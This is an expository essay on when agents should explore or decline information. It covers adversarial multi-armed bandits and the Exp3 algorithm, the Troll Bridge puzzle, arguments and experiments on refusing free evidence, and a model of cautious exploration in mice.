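The options so far changed regardless of what the agent did. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a rigged casino whose owner decides what each slot machine pays in each round. The owner can't set every payoff to zero, because then nobody would come, but can try to put the good payoffs on machines the gambler won't play.

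An owner who knows the gambler's rule can easily leave the gambler with nothing if the rule is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice after the same history. Suppose there are two machines. In each round, the owner works out which machine the rule will choose, makes that machine pay 0 and makes the other pay 1. After n rounds the gambler has nothing, but the two machines have offered n between them, so at least one would have paid n/2 or more to somebody who played it every time. The owner can simulate the whole game and fix all the payoffs before the gambler arrives.

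An agent's regret is the total it would have earned from the best single option over the same rounds, minus the total it actually earned. The gambler's regret here is at least n/2, and a cleverer deterministic rule would not have helped. Choosing the option with the highest Gittins index or the highest upper confidence bound is a deterministic rule, apart from ties. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) confirms that the regret of such rules can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when the payoffs can follow any sequence. These rules work very well when each machine has fixed odds, but an owner who knows which rule the gambler uses can exploit its assumption that the odds are fixed.

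The gambler can defend themselves by tossing a coin to choose a machine. If the owner can't predict the toss, each play has an even chance of landing on the machine that pays 1, so the gambler can expect to earn n/2. But a gambler who only tosses a coin learns nothing. If one machine always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, they still expect to earn n/2, while playing the better machine every time would earn n. They need to favour the machine that has done better without becoming predictable.

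### How Exp3 works

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, solve this problem with an algorithm called Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It assumes only that each payoff lies between 0 and 1. Each of the K options starts with a weight of 1, and the agent chooses a number γ between 0 and 1 that controls how much it explores. In each round it does the following:

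1. It gives each option a probability of (1 − γ) × (the option's share of the total weight) + γ/K.
2. It draws an option at random with these probabilities and receives the payoff x.
3. It divides x by the probability p that it had given to the option it drew. This is its estimate of that option's payoff, and its estimate for every other option is 0.
4. It multiplies each option's weight by e^(γ × estimate/K).

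The agent estimates an option's payoff x as x/p if it chose that option, which happens with probability p, and as 0 otherwise. This estimate is right on average, even though the agent sees only one payoff per round, because dividing by p corrects for how rarely the agent tries the option. If the agent tries an option a quarter of the time, each payoff it sees from that option counts four times.

Suppose there are two machines, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and γ is 0.2. The agent draws the first machine and gets 1, so its estimate is 1/0.5 = 2, the machine's weight rises to e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, and its probability rises to 0.54. If the agent then draws the second machine and also gets 1, the estimate is 1/0.46 ≈ 2.17, and that machine's weight rises to 1.24. The agent now slightly favours the second machine, because it was less likely to draw that machine when it got the reward.

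The γ/K in the first step guarantees that the agent keeps trying everything. Auer and colleagues explain that without it, the agent might give up on an option that paid badly at first and never see the large payoffs that came later. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse a version that leaves this term out and adds up estimated losses instead of gains. If the agent knows the number of rounds n in advance and adjusts its weights at the right speed, its expected regret against payoffs fixed beforehand is at most

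√(2nK ln K).

With two machines, this bound on regret is about 17 for 100 rounds, 167 for 10,000 rounds and 1,665 for a million. The average per round falls from 0.17 to less than 0.002, whereas the owner could keep a deterministic gambler's average regret at 0.5 or more forever. An agent that doesn't know how long the game will last can still guarantee regret of at most 2√(nK ln K). *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) keeps that guarantee with an average computation per round that no longer grows with the number of options.

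No method can do much better. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for any rule there are payoffs that make its regret over n tries at least √(nK)/20. Their proof uses machines with fixed odds. At least one of the K machines gets no more than n/K tries, which is too few to tell whether its chance of paying is 1/2 or very slightly higher. So if an agent randomises well, its worst-case regret is only slightly higher when an adversary sets the payoffs than when the odds are fixed but the machines are hard to tell apart.

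The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it compares the agent only with someone who played one machine throughout. If every machine pays badly, an agent with low regret still earns very little. If the best machine keeps changing, playing any single machine throughout is a low standard to match. Auer and colleagues also compare the agent with sequences of choices that switch between machines, but their bound on regret grows with the number of switches. The bound becomes trivial when the sequence switches in nearly every round, so randomising offers no useful guarantee when the best machine changes that often.

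Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi acknowledge that regret is hard to interpret when the owner watches the gambler and adapts, because the payoffs would have been different if the gambler had chosen differently. For example, a restaurant might give large portions to newcomers and small ones to regulars. A diner who has had one large dinner at each of ten restaurants can't conclude that they would have eaten well by going to the same one ten times.

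### Exploration that looks aimless

An Exp3 agent keeps returning to a machine with a terrible record, at unpredictable times and for no visible reason. With two machines and γ set to 0.2, it chooses even the worse machine with a probability of at least 10% in every round. An observer could easily mistake it for an agent that is curious or bored, or for one whose designers force it to act at random every so often.

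*Musings on Exploration* criticises forced random steps because they ignore what the agent has already learned. That criticism is much weaker here. If an opponent sets the payoffs, nine failures in a row don't guarantee that the tenth try will fail, and the opponent may have arranged them to drive the agent away. But the post's other criticism, that an agent which keeps trying everything will eventually fall into a trap, still applies. Exp3 is safe only because its payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a bad choice has no lasting effect.

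An Exp3 agent randomises both to gather information and to be unpredictable, and only the first of these is a reason to explore. Exp3 is a variant of an earlier algorithm, Hedge, in which the agent sees what every option paid after each round. A Hedge agent therefore has nothing to learn by trying one option instead of another. It still has to choose at random, because an owner who could predict its choice would make that option pay nothing.

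### An environment that punishes exploring

Being unpredictable protects the agent only if the opponent has to set the payoffs without knowing which action the agent will randomly pick. The troll in the Troll Bridge puzzle from *Musings on Exploration* reacts to the agent's reason for acting, and blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of an exploration step. The agent gets 0.5 for staying put and 1 for crossing safely.

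Suppose an agent learns by averaging its results and starts with an estimate of 0.4 for crossing. It stays put except on exploration steps, which all end in an explosion, so its estimate falls and it never crosses deliberately. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.7 crosses deliberately in the first ordinary round, gets 1, and keeps crossing as long as its exploration steps are rare. Both agents see only true results, but the first never learns that it could cross safely.

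The post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the underlying results to Sam Eisenstat, doesn't regard this as a real example of the puzzle. An agent that gets burned every time it puts its hand in the fire is right to stop, and a more optimistic one would have got across. The post is about agents that reason about their own logic, for which the refusal to cross is inevitable. In its first version, crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and an explosion is worth −10. The agent takes whichever action it can prove to be best, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. The agent can then reason as follows:

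1. Suppose I have proved that crossing leads to −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would do that only if I had also proved that crossing leads to something better.
3. Then I have proved two incompatible things, my logic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, it really does.

By Löb's theorem, a system of logic that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, so it does not cross.

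An agent that relies on proof has some reason to refuse, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But an agent that weighs probabilities also refuses. This agent has a rule that makes it cross if it is ever certain that it won't, and the troll blows up the bridge only if it crosses because of that rule. The agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it refuses where one would expect it to accept a small risk for a likely gain of 10. It would refuse even if an explosion lost it only 0.000001. A learning agent can cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

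This rule has the same purpose as the exploration steps in some decision theories. In the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one commenter calls this kind of exploration "a hack", and another asks why almost every algorithm for choosing among slot machines then relies on exploration. Those algorithms explore to inform later rounds, but an agent that faces a single choice has no later rounds. The logical form of Troll Bridge is mostly a problem for exploration steps in single choices.

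### Whether the test is fair

*Musings on Exploration* calls Troll Bridge an unfair test because a similar troll could defeat almost any way of exploring. For example, if an agent gives options a bonus for the information they would provide, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large enough. It could do the same to a person by blowing up the bridge whenever they feel like trying something unusual to see what happens. The post compares exploration to a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign treatments at random so that nothing else can explain the results. Troll Bridge takes away this ability to find out what causes what, and the post argues that we shouldn't demand the best possible behaviour from an agent that has lost it.

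This is a reasonable defence of the agent, but such environments can still exist. Someone who invents an emergency to find out whether a friend would help may lose the friend, even if the friend would have come at once in a real one. The test fails because the friend cares about the reason for the request. A person who knows this has a reason not to run such tests, and has to learn about the friendship in other ways.

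As far as the post's author can tell, Thompson sampling is the only strategy without some exploration behaviour that a troll could target. A commenter objects that it is vulnerable too, because it picks at random which hypothesis to act on. The author replies that the puzzle depends on crossing having two separate causes, the agent's belief that crossing is best and an exploration step, whereas an agent that uses Thompson sampling always chooses by the same method. But the author concedes that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

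The commenter seems to be right. Whether an act counts as exploring depends on the agent's reasons, so a troll that can read those reasons can always punish exploration. The agent's best protection is that few real opponents can read its reasons.

### When somebody else chose the options

Sellers, employers and hosts often decide which options other people see. They rarely have a troll's powers, but they have their own interests, and someone who distrusts them may suspect them of leaving out good options or offering bad ones.

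Suppose a shop displays a camera that would leave a customer 0.6 better off after paying for it. The customer thinks there is a chance h that the shop is keeping a better one in the back, which would leave them 0.9 better off. Asking takes time worth 0.05 and has an expected gain of 0.3h, so the customer should ask if h is more than 1/6. As with option B, the reason to look comes from distrust, since a customer who trusts the seller to display the best camera has no reason to ask.

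Now suppose the customer believes there is nothing better in the back, but thinks there is a chance d that the camera on display is faulty and would leave them 1 worse off. Buying it is worth 0.6 × (1 − d) − d = 0.6 − 1.6d. If they can't test the camera, they should walk away when d is more than 3/8, and they learn nothing by doing so. Kadane's explanation of why people avoid the unknown urn depends on this suspicion of a bad bargain.

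A dishonest seller can make a customer suspect both that the shop is hiding good cameras to get rid of bad ones and that any camera brought out from the back room may be bad too. This customer has more reason to explore than a trusting one, but should do so in another shop. Similarly, a gambler who suspects the casino of moving the good payoffs among machines should spread their bets over many machines, while one who suspects that every machine loses should stop playing. The casino needs customers, which gives gamblers some protection against the second possibility, but this only guarantees that someone wins occasionally.

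The customer also has to consider whether the seller predicted where they would look. If most people search only the shelf at eye level, the seller can put the worst bargains there, and a customer who picks shelves at random will be harder to exploit. If suspicious customers usually ask what is in the back, the seller can plant an ordinary camera there at a higher price, so that it looks like a secret to the customers who ask.

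## Distrust of the information: when declining a free look is rational

So far, the agent with the two boxes has always seen what the unknown box paid. Suppose instead that it opens the unknown box in the first round but won't find out what it earned until the game ends. Before choosing again, it can read a report of whether the box paid, and it knows that the report is wrong with probability r.

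After a report of success, the agent's estimate of the box's chance of paying is (1 − r) × 2/3 + r × 1/3 = (2 − r)/3. After a report of failure, it is (1 + r)/3. The two reports are equally likely. If r is below 1/2, the agent should open the unknown box again after a report of success and take the sure 0.5 after a report of failure. Reading the report then raises the expected payoff by 1/2 × [(2 − r)/3 − 1/2] = (1 − 2r)/12. If r is above 1/2, the report is wrong more often than it is right, so the agent should open the box after a report of failure and take the sure 0.5 after a report of success. In both cases, the report is worth |1 − 2r|/12.

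| Chance that the report is wrong | Gain for an agent that interprets it correctly | Gain for an agent that always believes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.042 | −0.042 |
| 1 | 0.083 | −0.083 |

A source known to be always wrong is as useful to the first agent as one that is always right, and only a source that is wrong exactly half the time is worthless. An agent that will believe the report whatever the error rate r gains (1 − 2r)/12, which is a loss when r exceeds 1/2. If it can foresee that loss, it should refuse to read the report, even for free.

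The source is equally unreliable for both agents, so the reason to refuse must also depend on how the agent expects to respond to the information. Similarly, someone who knows that flattery works on them may be wise to avoid flatterers, although a more level-headed person could learn something from what flatterers choose to praise.

Ahmed and Salow give a similar example in *Don't Look Now*, using a racing tip. Suppose a bet on a horse wins or loses $1. The horse wins 30% of the time when the tipster predicts a win and 60% of the time when the tipster predicts a loss, and the two predictions are equally common. Without the tip, the horse has a 45% chance of winning, so the bet isn't worth making. A listener who knows the tipster's record can gain an average of 10 cents by betting only when the tipster predicts a loss. Whatever the listener thinks of the tipster's reliability, hearing the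 tip can't lower their expected winnings, as long as they act on that opinion.

### True answers that mislead

Even a truthful source can mislead someone who takes its answers at face value. In an example from Pettigrew, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If asked, its owner will say "rose or teal" when it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can then accept or decline a gamble that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise.

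If you don't ask, you will decline, because the gamble is worth −1/3 on average. If you ask and take the answer at face value, you will think teal has an even chance whichever answer you get, so you will always accept and lose 1/3 on average. But if you know how the owner chooses an answer, you can tell that "teal or ochre" means ochre. You will then accept only after hearing "rose or teal", and gain 1/3 on average.

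Whether to ask can also depend on the decision. Pettigrew describes an investigator who thinks a company's chief executive, finance chief and operations chief are equally likely to have committed a fraud. The chief executive's assistant knows who did it. The assistant will name either of the other two if they are guilty, but will protect a guilty chief executive by blaming one of them. Suppose the investigator will believe whatever the assistant says, and is considering an act that gains 1 if the chief executive is innocent and loses 3 if not. The investigator would rightly decline to act now, but any interview would convince them that the chief executive is innocent and lead them to act, so they should skip it. If nobody can prosecute the chief executive anyway, and the investigator only has to decide how to proceed against the other two, the interview is worth having.

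Ahmed and Salow argue that even a careful enough agent can have reason to refuse a free look. They describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. You can judge its position only to within one step, so if it points to 52, your evidence is that it points to 51, 52 or 53. Before looking, you can buy a bet that the number is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins.

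Without looking, you would buy neither bet, because each has a 50% chance of winning. If you look and the hand is at 52, two of the three positions you can't rule out are odd, so you buy the bet on odd, which loses. If the hand is at 53, you buy the bet on even, which also loses. You can know all this beforehand, so you should expect to lose 60 cents by looking.

Ahmed and Salow argue that you don't know exactly what your evidence is. If you knew it was "51, 52 or 53", you could infer that the hand is at 52. But if the hand were at 53, which you can't rule out, your evidence would be "52, 53 or 54", and a glance at an unmarked clock doesn't let you tell the two apart. They also argue that evidence can guide you even if you don't know you have it, which some may deny. They give the example of a dog that smells no trace of its quarry on two of three paths and runs down the third, acting rationally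 on its belief without knowing that it has one.

A further objection is that a glance might make you 80% confident of the true position and 10% confident of each neighbour. You would then buy the winning bet, so looking would be a good idea. I think this describes many glances reasonably well, so the example depends on an unsettled question about perception. But Ahmed and Salow only need the case to be possible to show that "look before you leap, if looking is free" isn't a platitude. They replace it with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking at the clock is a bad idea because it doesn't make your bet depend in the right way on whether the number is odd or even.

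### What it takes to trust a source

Philosophers' best-known account of what it means to trust a source's probabilities is the Reflection principle, under which you would adopt those probabilities as your own if you learned them. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that this is too strict, because it rules out trusting any source that might be unsure of its own reliability.

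Suppose you want to trust the better of two doctors, Adams and Baker, and you think each is equally likely to be the better one. Adams is 90% confident that Adams is better, and Baker is 80% confident that Baker is. If you learn that the better doctor's opinions are those of Adams, Reflection tells you to be 90% confident that Adams is better. But you have just learned that Adams is better, so you should be certain. You can't follow Reflection here, but you would still be glad to let the better doctor bet for you on who is better, because either doctor, if better, is closer to the truth than you are.

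Some philosophers have repaired Reflection by telling you to adopt the opinions the source would have if it also learned that it was the one to trust. Dorst and colleagues show that this version is too weak. Suppose each of two doctors is 80% confident that the other is better. On learning that they are the better doctor, either would become certain of it, and so would you, so the repaired principle is satisfied. But if you let the better doctor choose your bet on which of them is better, and the bet wins or loses 1, they will always pick the other doctor and you will lose 1.

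Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between these two, called total trust. Let X be any quantity, such as next month's rainfall, and let t be any number. Let E be your expectation and S(X) the source's estimate of X. You totally trust the source if

E(X | S(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every X and t. In other words, if you learned only that the source expects at least 5 mm of rain, you would expect at least 5 mm too.

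They prove that you totally trust a source exactly when, for every decision you might face, you would rather have someone choose using the source's probabilities than your own. An example illustrates part of the proof. Suppose that on learning that the source expects at least 5 mm, you would expect only 4 mm, and that you must choose between a contract that pays $1 per millimetre and a fixed payment of just under $5. Someone using the source's probabilities would take the contract whenever the source expects at least 5 mm, but in those cases you expect it to pay only $4. You would expect to do better by taking the fixed payment.

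The condition has to cover quantities as well as probabilities of events. Dorst had suggested earlier that a condition on probabilities might be enough, but a computer search found a counterexample. In it, a source meets the weaker condition but always favours a bet on which you expect to lose 0.26. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, if "reasonable" is defined very broadly.

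### Trusting a forecaster without copying her

Most sources deserve trust only about some things. *Local Trust*, a post explaining this theory, gives the example of weather forecasters, whose probabilities you should use when deciding whether to take an umbrella, but not when buying shares. It also describes a forecaster, Alice, whom you can totally trust about rain without matching her opinions.

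Alice always forecasts a 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% chance of rain. Before hearing from her, you think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learn only that her forecast is at least 75%, your probability becomes 75%. But if you learn that it is exactly 75%, your probability becomes 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. These figures require five out of six of her high forecasts to be 75% and the rest to be 100%, since 5/6 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.75.

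Suppose a bet on rain costs 72 cents and pays $1. On your own, you would refuse it. If Alice decides for you, she will accept it whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%. It rains 75% of the time when she accepts, so you gain an average of 3 cents each time she does. You would rather let her decide than choose without her.

You would do better still by hearing her forecast and deciding for yourself. You would refuse the bet when she forecasts 75%, because you would then think the chance of rain is only 70%, and accept it when she forecasts 100%, for a gain of 28 cents. That averages about 4.7 cents per high forecast. So you can regard Alice as a better judge of rain than you are now and still have something to add once you hear her forecast, which you would not if you followed Reflection.

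### From experts to exploration

A source can be worth hearing even if you don't fully trust it. The agent with the two boxes should not adopt the opinions of a reporter who is always wrong, but it should want to read the report. It only has to trust its own probabilities after reading.

Pettigrew applies the theorem by treating the agent's later self as the expert. An agent prefers to gather free evidence before every decision it might face if and only if it totally trusts the probabilities it will end up with. Dorst and colleagues suggest that a change of opinion counts as genuine learning only if the person would defer to the new opinions beforehand.

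This is arguably what it means to trust what exploration will teach. That is an interpretation rather than a theorem, but it seems natural because opening an unknown box or eating at a new restaurant is a way of gathering evidence. On this interpretation, an agent that trusts exploration trusts the environment to give it usable evidence and trusts itself to use that evidence well. A diner who always loves the food when the waiter is charming may doubt what a visit would teach them, even if nothing about the restaurant is deceptive.

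Total trust concerns only what the agent will believe, so an agent can have it and still refuse to explore because the option is expensive or may hold a trap. Most explorers also need less than total trust, which covers every possible decision. Pettigrew points out that looking at an unmarked clock is a good idea if you are betting on which half of the dial the hand is in, but a bad idea if you are betting on odd or even. A diner who only wants to know where to eat next Friday needs to trust little beyond what they will learn about dinners.

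### Evidence that blurs the odds

The agent with the two boxes knew how likely the report was to be wrong. If it were unsure but could assign probabilities to the possible values of r, it could use the expected value of r in the same formula. But some philosophers think a rational agent may have no definite probability for some things, and should then use a set of probabilities. Such an agent can prefer not to receive free evidence even if it would interpret the evidence correctly.

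Suppose the agent regards every value of r from 0 to 1 as possible and favours none of them. The known box now pays 0.45. Before reading the report, the agent expects 0.5 from the unknown box, whatever the value of r. After either report, its estimate could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. An agent that ranks options by their worst expected payoff, a rule called Γ-maximin, will then choose the known box. It expects 0.45 if it reads the report and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it would pay nearly 0.05 not to read it.

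*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that this can happen even when the evidence is certainly true. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Half of the twenty marbles are black and half are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. One marble is drawn from an urn chosen by a fair coin. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

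Now suppose you can first learn which urn the coin picked. That urn might hold anything from no black marbles to ten, so your probability of black widens from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this widening dilation. The bet's expected value could then be anything from −1 to 3, and under Γ-maximin you would refuse it and get 0. You know beforehand that this will happen whichever urn it is, so you would pay any price below 1 to avoid learning which one it is.

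Bradley and Steele see a conflict between three plausible-looking claims: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, having imprecise probabilities is not, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise probabilities sometimes allows paying to avoid free evidence. They favour a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the agent's set. They prove that this rule may allow the agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. They also cite earlier work showing that no rule for imprecise probabilities can do better.

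Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, replies that agents with imprecise probabilities can value evidence in another sense, because they still defer to their better-informed selves. In one example, your friend Jack knows whether some claim is true, while you have no idea. He takes a coin that you know is fair, paints over both sides, and writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. When the coin lands, you see one of the answers but can't tell whether it is the true one. Your probability of heads therefore spreads from one half to the whole range between 0 and 1, whichever side comes up.

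Under an imprecise version of Reflection, you would have to adopt that whole range before the toss, even though you know the coin is fair. Molinari rejects that version and proposes two weaker principles, based on total trust, that such agents satisfy.

This reply shows that dilation doesn't force an agent to distrust its future self in every sense. But as Molinari acknowledges, the agent might still pay to avoid looking. Bradley and Steele's result matters more for explaining exploration because it concerns what the agent will choose. If they are right about the decision rule, an agent with imprecise probabilities can rationally refuse a free look but never has to.

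### When looking changes the situation

Ahmed and Salow stress that Good's theorem also assumes that making the observation doesn't affect anything else that determines whether the agent's acts succeed. Other people can make this assumption false. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game from the economist Martin Osborne in which a player is worse off when others know that the player has information.

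The first player can play safe and get 1, or cooperate. The second player can choose a compromise or one of two selfish moves. If the first player cooperates, a compromise gives both players 2, while a selfish move gives the first player nothing and the second either 3 or nothing, depending on which of two equally likely states is true.

If neither player knows the state, a selfish move would give the second player only 1.5 on average, so the second player compromises and both get 2. If the second player learns the state and the first knows this, the first foresees a selfish move and plays safe, which leaves the second with at most 1.5. So the second player should turn down the information, even if it is free.

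Defenders of Good's theorem can reply that this look isn't free, since the second player loses the other's cooperation by looking. If the second player could look in secret, the first would still cooperate and the second would get 3, so the harm comes from being seen to look. Wheeler accepts that the theorem is valid but argues that it also has exceptions outside games, because dilation can make information unwelcome to someone deciding alone.

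Bradley and Steele make a similar distinction about someone who doesn't want to hear how a novel ends. Knowing the ending itself spoils the book, so the information isn't free and refusing it doesn't contradict the theorem. The same is true of someone who doesn't want to hear about their own surprise party.

Whether an agent should accept free information also depends on how it evaluates its own acts. Some decision theories value each act by supposing that the agent performs it. Evidential decision theory does this by treating the agent's choice as evidence about the world, and it doesn't always favour free information. Pettigrew reports a theorem by the philosopher Michael Nielsen that, among these theories, the ones that always favour it are a particular kind of causal decision theory. They suppose an act by moving the probability of each possible world to worlds in which the agent performs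 the act. Whether the theorem counts against evidential decision theory depends on how confident one is that refusing free information is irrational.

### Sensitivity to risk

Good's theorem allows for ordinary caution. Someone who values each extra pound less than the last will turn down some gambles that would make them richer on average, but they can still maximise expected utility. The theorem can fail when they care about the spread of possible utilities as well as the average.

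Pettigrew illustrates this with a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose you hold one of 100 lottery tickets and face the following choices, one at a time.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| First choice, risky | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| Second choice, safe | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| Second choice, risky | £0 | £0 | £5m |

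Allais claimed that many people prefer the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second, and that this is rational. Suppose someone with these preferences can learn whether their ticket is among the first 89 before choosing. If it isn't, both choices are between £1m for sure and a 10 in 11 chance of £5m. If they would then gamble, looking would lead them to take the risky option in the first choice, which they thought was worse before they looked. If they would take the sure million, looking would lead them to take the safe option in the second choice, which they thought was worse before they looked. So in one of the two choices, they would pay not to know.

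So any decision theory that allows these preferences will sometimes recommend refusing free information. Pettigrew lists several such theories, including the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. A defender of expected utility can treat this as a good reason to think the preferences are irrational, though Pettigrew notes that people are reluctant to call them that. Buchak's defenders can instead accept that it is sometimes worth giving something up to stay ignorant.

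Like the agent that believes every report, the person in this example expects the information to change their choice in a way they don't approve of now. If they could commit to their present choice, they could hear the news without harm.

### What people do with unwelcome or unreliable information

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, tested whether people prefer to know less when true information makes the odds unclear. Participants bet on whether a ball drawn from an urn of 21 would have a low number (1 or 2) or a high one (3 or 4), and got €10 if they were right and €4 if not. Five balls were green and marked 1, and five were blue and marked 2. The other eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportions. Participants knew that the chance of a high number was exactly 11/21.

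Participants then chose between the same bets on a second urn of the same kind, but this time they first learned the colour of the drawn ball. A green ball was either one of five marked 1 or one of an unknown number marked 3, so the chance of a high number could be anything from 0 to 11/16. Every payoff on this urn was €0.50 higher. Finally, they chose which of their two bets to keep.

A person who thinks 3s and 4s are equally likely would still put the chance of a high number at 11/21 after learning the colour, so they should take the extra €0.50. But 62% of participants were averse to the information. These participants were also more likely to be averse to ambiguity in other choices, which fits the idea that they disliked the ambiguous odds. Kops and Pasichnichenko argue that confusion, indifference and anxiety don't explain the result.

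This is good evidence that true information can make a bet less attractive, but only indirect evidence that people would refuse to look. When participants turned down the bet that came with information, they already knew the colour of the ball from the second urn. Nobody had asked them beforehand whether they wanted to know it.

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested this more directly, using messages of unknown reliability. People could bet $20 on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then reported the ball's colour, truthfully or falsely depending on a chip drawn from a bag with unknown proportions of two other colours. This closely resembles the two-box report with an unknown r. Participants also chose whether to get a message, with up to $5 added to or taken from their possible winnings if they did.

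If people's probabilities dilate as common theories predict, those who dislike ambiguity should value the bet less after either message and pay to avoid hearing it. They mostly did neither. Most of the sample was averse or neutral to ambiguity, and more than half of this group didn't change their valuation of the bet after a message. The ambiguity-averse typically valued getting a message at zero. People who liked ambiguity valued the bet substantially more after a message, though many still valued getting one at close to zero.

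Most participants therefore behaved like an agent that thinks the report is wrong half the time and ignores it. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that participants may update in a way that avoids dilation, or may choose not to process information that would only make them worse off. Either would remove the reason to pay to avoid the report.

The results of the two experiments may differ because one kind of information is easier to ignore. After hearing a message that may be false, people can go back to thinking of an urn with 50 balls of each colour, but once they know that the ball is green, they can't easily go back to thinking that it might be blue. The experiments also measured aversion in different ways, so testing this explanation would require having people decide beforehand whether to receive each kind of information.

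## Why agents hold back from the unknown: fear, dislike of unknown odds, or lack of interest

A mouse that keeps away from a strange object may be afraid of it, or may not care what it is. A person who turns down an unfamiliar bet may fear a loss, dislike not knowing the odds, or see nothing in it worth finding out. Researchers can't tell these causes apart by recording only whether the agent approached, so they also need to know how it approaches, how its behaviour changes with experience, or what it would give up to get the same knowledge some other way.

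### Mice and a strange object

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled the behaviour of 26 mice from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues. The experimenters put an unfamiliar object near one corner of an open arena that the mice already knew. The object was harmless and offered no reward, and the mice were free to visit or ignore it.

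Every mouse began with what Akiti and colleagues call a tail-behind approach, keeping its nose closer to the object than its tail for the whole visit. Shen and Dayan treat this as a cautious posture that makes escape easier. Twelve "brave" mice later approached confidently, no longer keeping their tails back. They explored the object intensively for a while and then lost interest. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident, but kept exploring at a steady level. The other nine, the "timid" mice, never approached confidently.

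In the model, a mouse repeatedly chooses between staying somewhere safe and visiting the object. Its choice depends on how dangerous it thinks the object is, how interested it is, and how heavily it weighs the worst outcomes.

The mouse believes a predator might notice it at the object, and that this becomes more likely the longer it stays. No predator ever came, so each visit could only lower its estimate of the danger. A safe short visit makes longer visits seem safer, because a longer visit includes a short one, but the mouse learns nothing from it about the extra danger of staying on. Suppose a mouse thinks a short visit carries a 10% risk and that staying longer adds a separate 30% risk. Its estimate for a long visit is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. After many safe short visits, that estimate falls to about 30%, and it won't fall further until the mouse stays longer.

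Shen and Dayan model the mouse's interest in the object as a pool of intrinsic reward. Visits drain the pool, and confident visits drain it faster, since a mouse that isn't watching for predators can pay more attention to the object. The pool refills while the mouse is away, as if the mouse were forgetting what it had learned or suspected that the object might have changed.

The rule for weighing bad outcomes, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst fraction α of what might happen. When α is 1, this is the ordinary expected value. Suppose a visit is worth 1 if nothing happens and −10 if a predator attacks, staying away is worth 0, and the mouse puts the chance of an attack at 5%. The visit's expected value is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so a mouse with α at 1 goes. A mouse with α at 0.5 considers only the worse half of the possibilities. The 5% chance of an attack makes up 10% of that half,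 so the visit is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the mouse stays away.

All the mice are cautious at first because the possible danger seems much greater than the possible reward. A brave mouse revises its estimate of the danger quickly and becomes confident while it is still interested. A timid mouse starts with a higher estimate of the danger of long visits and revises it slowly, so it makes only short visits. It finds nothing, and its interest fades faster than its fear, so it rarely goes back and never gathers enough evidence that the object is safe, which Shen and Dayan call self-censoring.

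This pattern depends on fading interest as well as fear. A timid mouse whose interest never faded would have kept visiting and might have got over its fear. Interest recovers while a mouse is away, so timid mice still returned now and then. The model predicts that even timid mice would eventually become confident, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

### What the mice's behaviour can separate

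Shen and Dayan checked their method by simulating mice with known characteristics and trying to recover those characteristics from the simulated behaviour. They did quite well at recovering the size of the pool of interest and how fast it refilled, but could not reliably recover a mouse's initial beliefs about danger or its value of α.

The model can distinguish a lack of interest from fear because interest mainly affects how often a mouse visits and when its visits become less frequent, while fear mainly affects its posture and how long it stays. A bored mouse would approach confidently but not often, whereas a frightened one might come often at first, but briefly and with its tail behind it.

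Mice that had met the object before give some support to this distinction. Akiti and colleagues put nine such mice in the arena with it, and eight behaved like brave mice. In the model, they began with less fear than the brave mice facing a new object, but also with less interest. Someone who measured only the time spent near the object could easily miss the lower interest, because less fear increases that time and less interest reduces it.

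We can't tell from the model whether a frightened mouse expects danger or gives extra weight to it. In the example above, a mouse with α at 0.5 that puts the chance of an attack at 5% values the visit at −0.1, and so does a mouse with α at 1 that puts the chance at 10%. Shen and Dayan found the same trade-off in their results. They could explain all the mice equally well by giving every mouse an α of 1 and varying only its beliefs, but they could not reproduce the different lengths of visit by giving every mouse the same beliefs and varying only α.

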